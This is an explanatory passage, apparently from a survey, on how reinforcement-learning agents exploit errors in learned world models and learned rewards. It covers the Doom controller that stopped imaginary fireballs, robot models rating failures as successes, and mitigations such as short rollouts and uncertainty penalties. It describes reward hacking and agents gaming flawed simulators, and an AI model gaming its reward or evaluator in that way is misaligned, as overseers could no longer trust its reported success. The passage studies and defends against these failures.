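Policy search compares many policies and keeps those with the highest predicted return, which favours policies that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 policies all succeed half the time, and the model's estimate for each is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but the best-looking policy will appear to succeed about 82% of the time. With only ten policies, that figure would be about 65%. Searching over more policies makes the overestimate larger even though the model is no less accurate.

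Reinforcement learning updates the policy step by step to raise the predicted return, and these updates also change which states the agent visits. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed learned simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy reaches.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that it ranks the wrong way round:

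$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi).$$

The paper proves that if policies can change their rule from step to step, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in the order of their real values, except in trivial cases where every policy has the same value. It extends the result to other large sets of policies. High average accuracy therefore doesn't prevent exploitation, since one badly overrated shortcut is enough to reverse a ranking. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find a pair of policies that the model misranks, or that the mistake will do much harm. Under a looser definition of exploitation, the paper also derives a horizon within which a model is safe to use.

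### Doom without fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration with the shooting game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

World Models trained a model on 10,000 recorded games of random play. A variational autoencoder compressed each image into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network predicted a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers, along with whether the player would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then trained entirely inside this model.

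In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing at all. It could also move in ways that made a fireball vanish as it began to form. Ha and Schmidhuber think such tricks were easier to find because the controller had access to the model's internal state, which no player of the real game has.

To remedy this, they raised the model's temperature, which sets how randomly it samples from its predicted distribution. The table shows average scores, with standard deviations, for controllers trained at five temperatures.

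| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the model got stuck in predictions where no monster fired. The controller earned a nearly perfect score there but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature made the predictions more random, which made exploiting the model's errors unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. At 1.30, the controller learned less because the imagined game was too hard, although its results varied less.

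Scores in the model can't be used to find the best temperature, because they fall steadily as the temperature rises, while the real score peaks at 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber found that peak by testing agents in the real game, which isn't possible for an environment nobody has encountered yet.

### Text worlds with new rooms

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict how text environments respond to an agent. They had seven agents act in each real environment and in its model, then replayed the actions the agents took in the model in the real environment. The table gives averages over the agents for the 7-billion-parameter model.

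| Environment | Correct single predictions | Success in reality | Success in the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

If every wrong prediction ruined an episode, only about half of 50-step episodes in SciWorld and 3% of ten-step games in TextWorld would survive. The replayed actions did far better than that, so many of the errors were evidently harmless. In TextWorld, for example, a different wording of the same situation counts as an error. WebShop is harder because the model has to make up search results. When the researchers started the model with real search results, the GPT-4o agent's success rate on replay rose from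 56% to nearly 100% of its real success rate.

They also tested ALFWorld with room layouts and room types not seen in training. The agents succeeded 48.7% of the time in the model and 53.6% in the real environment with new layouts, and 54.0% and 56.6% with new room types. These gaps are about as small as those for familiar homes. However, the model received a full description of each home at the start, including what was in the closed cupboards. The test therefore shows that the model can apply its learned rules to a new home when given a description, which is easier than inventing a realistic home.

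None of these agents had trained in the model, so they had not learned to exploit its errors, but some encountered them anyway. The GPT-4o-mini agent won every TextWorld game in the model, but its moves won only 69% of the games when replayed in the real environment. The model had learned from recordings of GPT-4o, which rarely contain some actions that weaker agents take. In SciWorld, training the model on the behaviour of four agents raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini's replayed moves from 49% to 81% of the rate it achieved by acting in the real environment. A policy in the middle of training also behaves differently from the one that produced the recordings, so it may encounter similar errors.

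### Robot models that predict success

Models that predict the results of a robot's actions often predict success for actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave one released model 484 action sequences that had failed in a simulator. The model scored 79% of them above 0.5 on its scale from failure to success. It scored successful sequences only 0.002 higher on average than failed ones, and its scores were no better than chance at telling the two apart.

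Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because a demonstration shows only one action in each situation, generally one that works, so a model can predict the recorded outcome without learning what other actions would do. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. After further training on both the failures and the remaining successes, the model rated 30% of the failures as successes. The rate was higher in three repeats of the training, and the average over all four runs was 38%.

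The repair also raised the share of successful sequences that the model rated as failures to 38%, compared with 31% for a model that got the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. A low rate of false successes is not enough on its own. On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures.

*DreamTrue* (2026) reports the same bias in video. Its baseline model often showed a robot completing a task after a grasp that failed in reality, and the model's estimates of success rates were off by 12.9 points on average. Further training reduced the average error to 7.1 points. A line fitted to the baseline's results implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time.

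Errors also seem more common in changed scenes, which imagined tasks are supposed to provide. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that imagines the results of its actions, and examines 20 of its failures in ordinary scenes and 20 in randomised ones. In the ordinary scenes, the policy correctly imagined 19 of the failures but chose the wrong actions. In the randomised scenes, 13 failures occurred because the policy misread the scene. Either events differed from what it had imagined, or it reached for the wrong object, as it had imagined.

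In *PlayWorld*, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88 across a varied set of policies. That is useful for comparing policies trained elsewhere, but a policy trained inside the model may have learned to exploit its errors. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers should instead judge a world model by how well policies trained in it perform in the real environment. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) runs a version of this test on two tasks, using a physics simulator in place of the real environment. Policies trained in each of seven world models did better than the imitation-trained policy they started from, but worse than policies trained in the simulator itself. Like the successes on real robots described earlier, this suggests that model errors reduce the benefit of imagined practice without eliminating it.

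### When the reward is learned too

An agent can also exploit a learned reward. In reward hacking, an agent scores well under a flawed reward function without doing what its designers wanted. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

In World-Gymnast, GPT-4o judges from the generated video whether the robot succeeded. It is told that the video may contain artefacts. This presumably keeps it from marking a good attempt as a failure because of a blurred image, but it might also lead it to count an attempt as a success when the carrot jumps onto the plate by itself. Sharma and colleagues list false verdicts among the method's limitations, warn that policies could exploit imaginary physics, and leave preventing reward hacking to later work.

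*WorldArena 2.0* compares three kinds of learned reward: a network trained to recognise success, a general vision-language model, and similarity to an image of the goal. The seven world models ranked similarly under all three, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. This agreement makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it doesn't measure how often a policy earned a high reward without succeeding at the task.

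*Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that its agents can't have been exploiting quirks of the simulator, because they improved on tests in real software. The improvement shows that they learned something useful, but they may also have picked up tricks that the tests didn't penalise.

### Short rollouts from real states

The most direct way to limit growing errors is to keep predictions short. MIER and Task-Aware Virtual Training predict only one step from each recorded state, and the latter also keeps nine-tenths of the real next state. WoVR allows longer predictions but starts some of them mid-task, from recorded states near a critical moment such as a failed grasp, so the model doesn't have to generate everything that led up to it.

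Jiang, Zhou and colleagues compared WoVR with two other ways of improving a policy trained on very few demonstrations. For each group of tasks, each method could use 2,500 recorded attempts from the LIBERO simulator.

| Further training | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO, an earlier world-model method | 50.9% | 13.8% |
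| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

The earlier method did not improve results on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. WoVR also uses a different video model and updates it during training, so short rollouts account for only part of its advantage. On a real Franka robot arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51% to 80% with WoVR, and to 65% with the earlier method.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides long tasks into stages and starts short rollouts at the beginning of each. On a real robot that packs a phone in four stages, the success rate rose from 30% to 75%.

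This method requires someone to record suitable starting states, but there are no recordings of the halfway point for a task that exists only in the model. A short rollout may also end before a mistake has had its effect, so the method needs a separate reward for each stage or an estimate of what comes later.

### Checking tasks and mixing in real ones

Including real tasks in training limits how much errors in the imagined ones can distort the policy. Latent Dynamics Mixture gives most of its workers real tasks, and DRED starts with real levels and gradually adds generated ones. Li, Wang and colleagues found in SciWorld that 1,000 successful runs from the model were as good for training an agent as 1,000 real ones. Using both sets was better than using either alone, though that also doubled the data. However, real tasks don't correct the errors in imagined ones, and a larger share of real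 tasks leaves less practice on unfamiliar cases.

Another safeguard is to check that a task has a solution. DRED accepts a generated level only after the agent has solved it, which works because an ordinary simulator enforces the rules. In a video model, the apparent solution could itself be an error. Sharma and colleagues told their image editor to add distracting objects only in ways that left the task achievable, but the instruction alone can't confirm that the editor complied. Xu and colleagues ran every altered sequence in a simulator or on a robot before labelling it. This is more reliable, but it requires some of the real or simulated trials that a world model is supposed to save.

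### Refreshing the model

As the policy changes, researchers can correct the model with data from the policy's latest behaviour. WoVR trains the first version of its model on 1,500 of its 2,500 recorded attempts, improves the policy inside that model, and then uses the new policy to collect the other 1,000.

In a curling-like task from Luo and colleagues, the first stone came to rest at the centre of the target, but their outdated, frozen model predicted that it would slide to the edge. The model then showed the second stone in the target while the real one was still sliding. Errors like these give imagined shots the wrong score, and the policy then trains on it. After the model learned from the robot's own attempts, its average pixel error over 64 episodes fell from 19.5 to 13.0. Those episodes were part of the new training data, so the comparison favours the updated model.

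Sharma and colleagues updated their model with about 100 real attempts at each of four tasks, and the agent's success rate at closing a drawer rose to 95%. But the agent had already reached 100% by practising that one scene in the original model, so it isn't clear that the update was necessary.

The kind of data matters too. Xu and colleagues compared their altered demonstrations with an equal number of fresh failures by the current policy. The gap between the model's ratings of successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and only 0.014 with the fresh failures. A fresh failure shows the result of one action, but not what a different action would have done in the same situation.

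Refreshing also requires access to the environment, so it can correct a model of the robot's current kitchen but provides no data on a kitchen the robot has not entered.

### Penalties for the unfamiliar

When no new data are available, the agent can avoid the parts of the model that seem unreliable. The usual method trains several models on the same data and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The agent then learns from a reduced reward,

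$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ measures the disagreement about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the models predict a return of 10 for a familiar route, with a total disagreement of 0.5, and a return of 14 for an unfamiliar one, with a disagreement of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the routes score 9.5 and 11, so the agent takes the unfamiliar one. With $\lambda = 2$, they score 9 and 8, so it takes the familiar one. The larger penalty protects the agent if the predicted return of 14 was an error, but makes it miss a better route if the prediction was correct.

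Running several models takes more computation, and their agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct. If they all learned only from successful demonstrations, they may all predict success for an action that fails. Ha and Schmidhuber judged that uncertainty estimates help somewhat but don't fully solve the problem.

The penalty also works against the purpose of imagined tasks, which is to give the agent practice outside its data, because models disagree most there. In Jeong and colleagues' tests with the ant, the directions that were hardest for an agent trained without imagined tasks tended to be those on which the decoders disagreed most, so a strong penalty would remove much of the practice that the agent needed. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same dilemma for methods that filter imagined experience, which discard useful material if the threshold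 is strict and admit states that the model can't predict if it is loose.

PLATO, Jeong and colleagues' method, is a compromise. Its agent still practises unfamiliar tasks but learns less from the steps where the decoders disagree. There is less reason to use a penalty when the model supplies only the rewards.

Ha and Schmidhuber suggest giving the agent a bonus in the real environment for reaching states that the model predicts badly, because the data it collects there would improve the model. The agent could still avoid uncertain states when it trains in imagination. The bonus works only for places the agent can visit before it has to perform in them.
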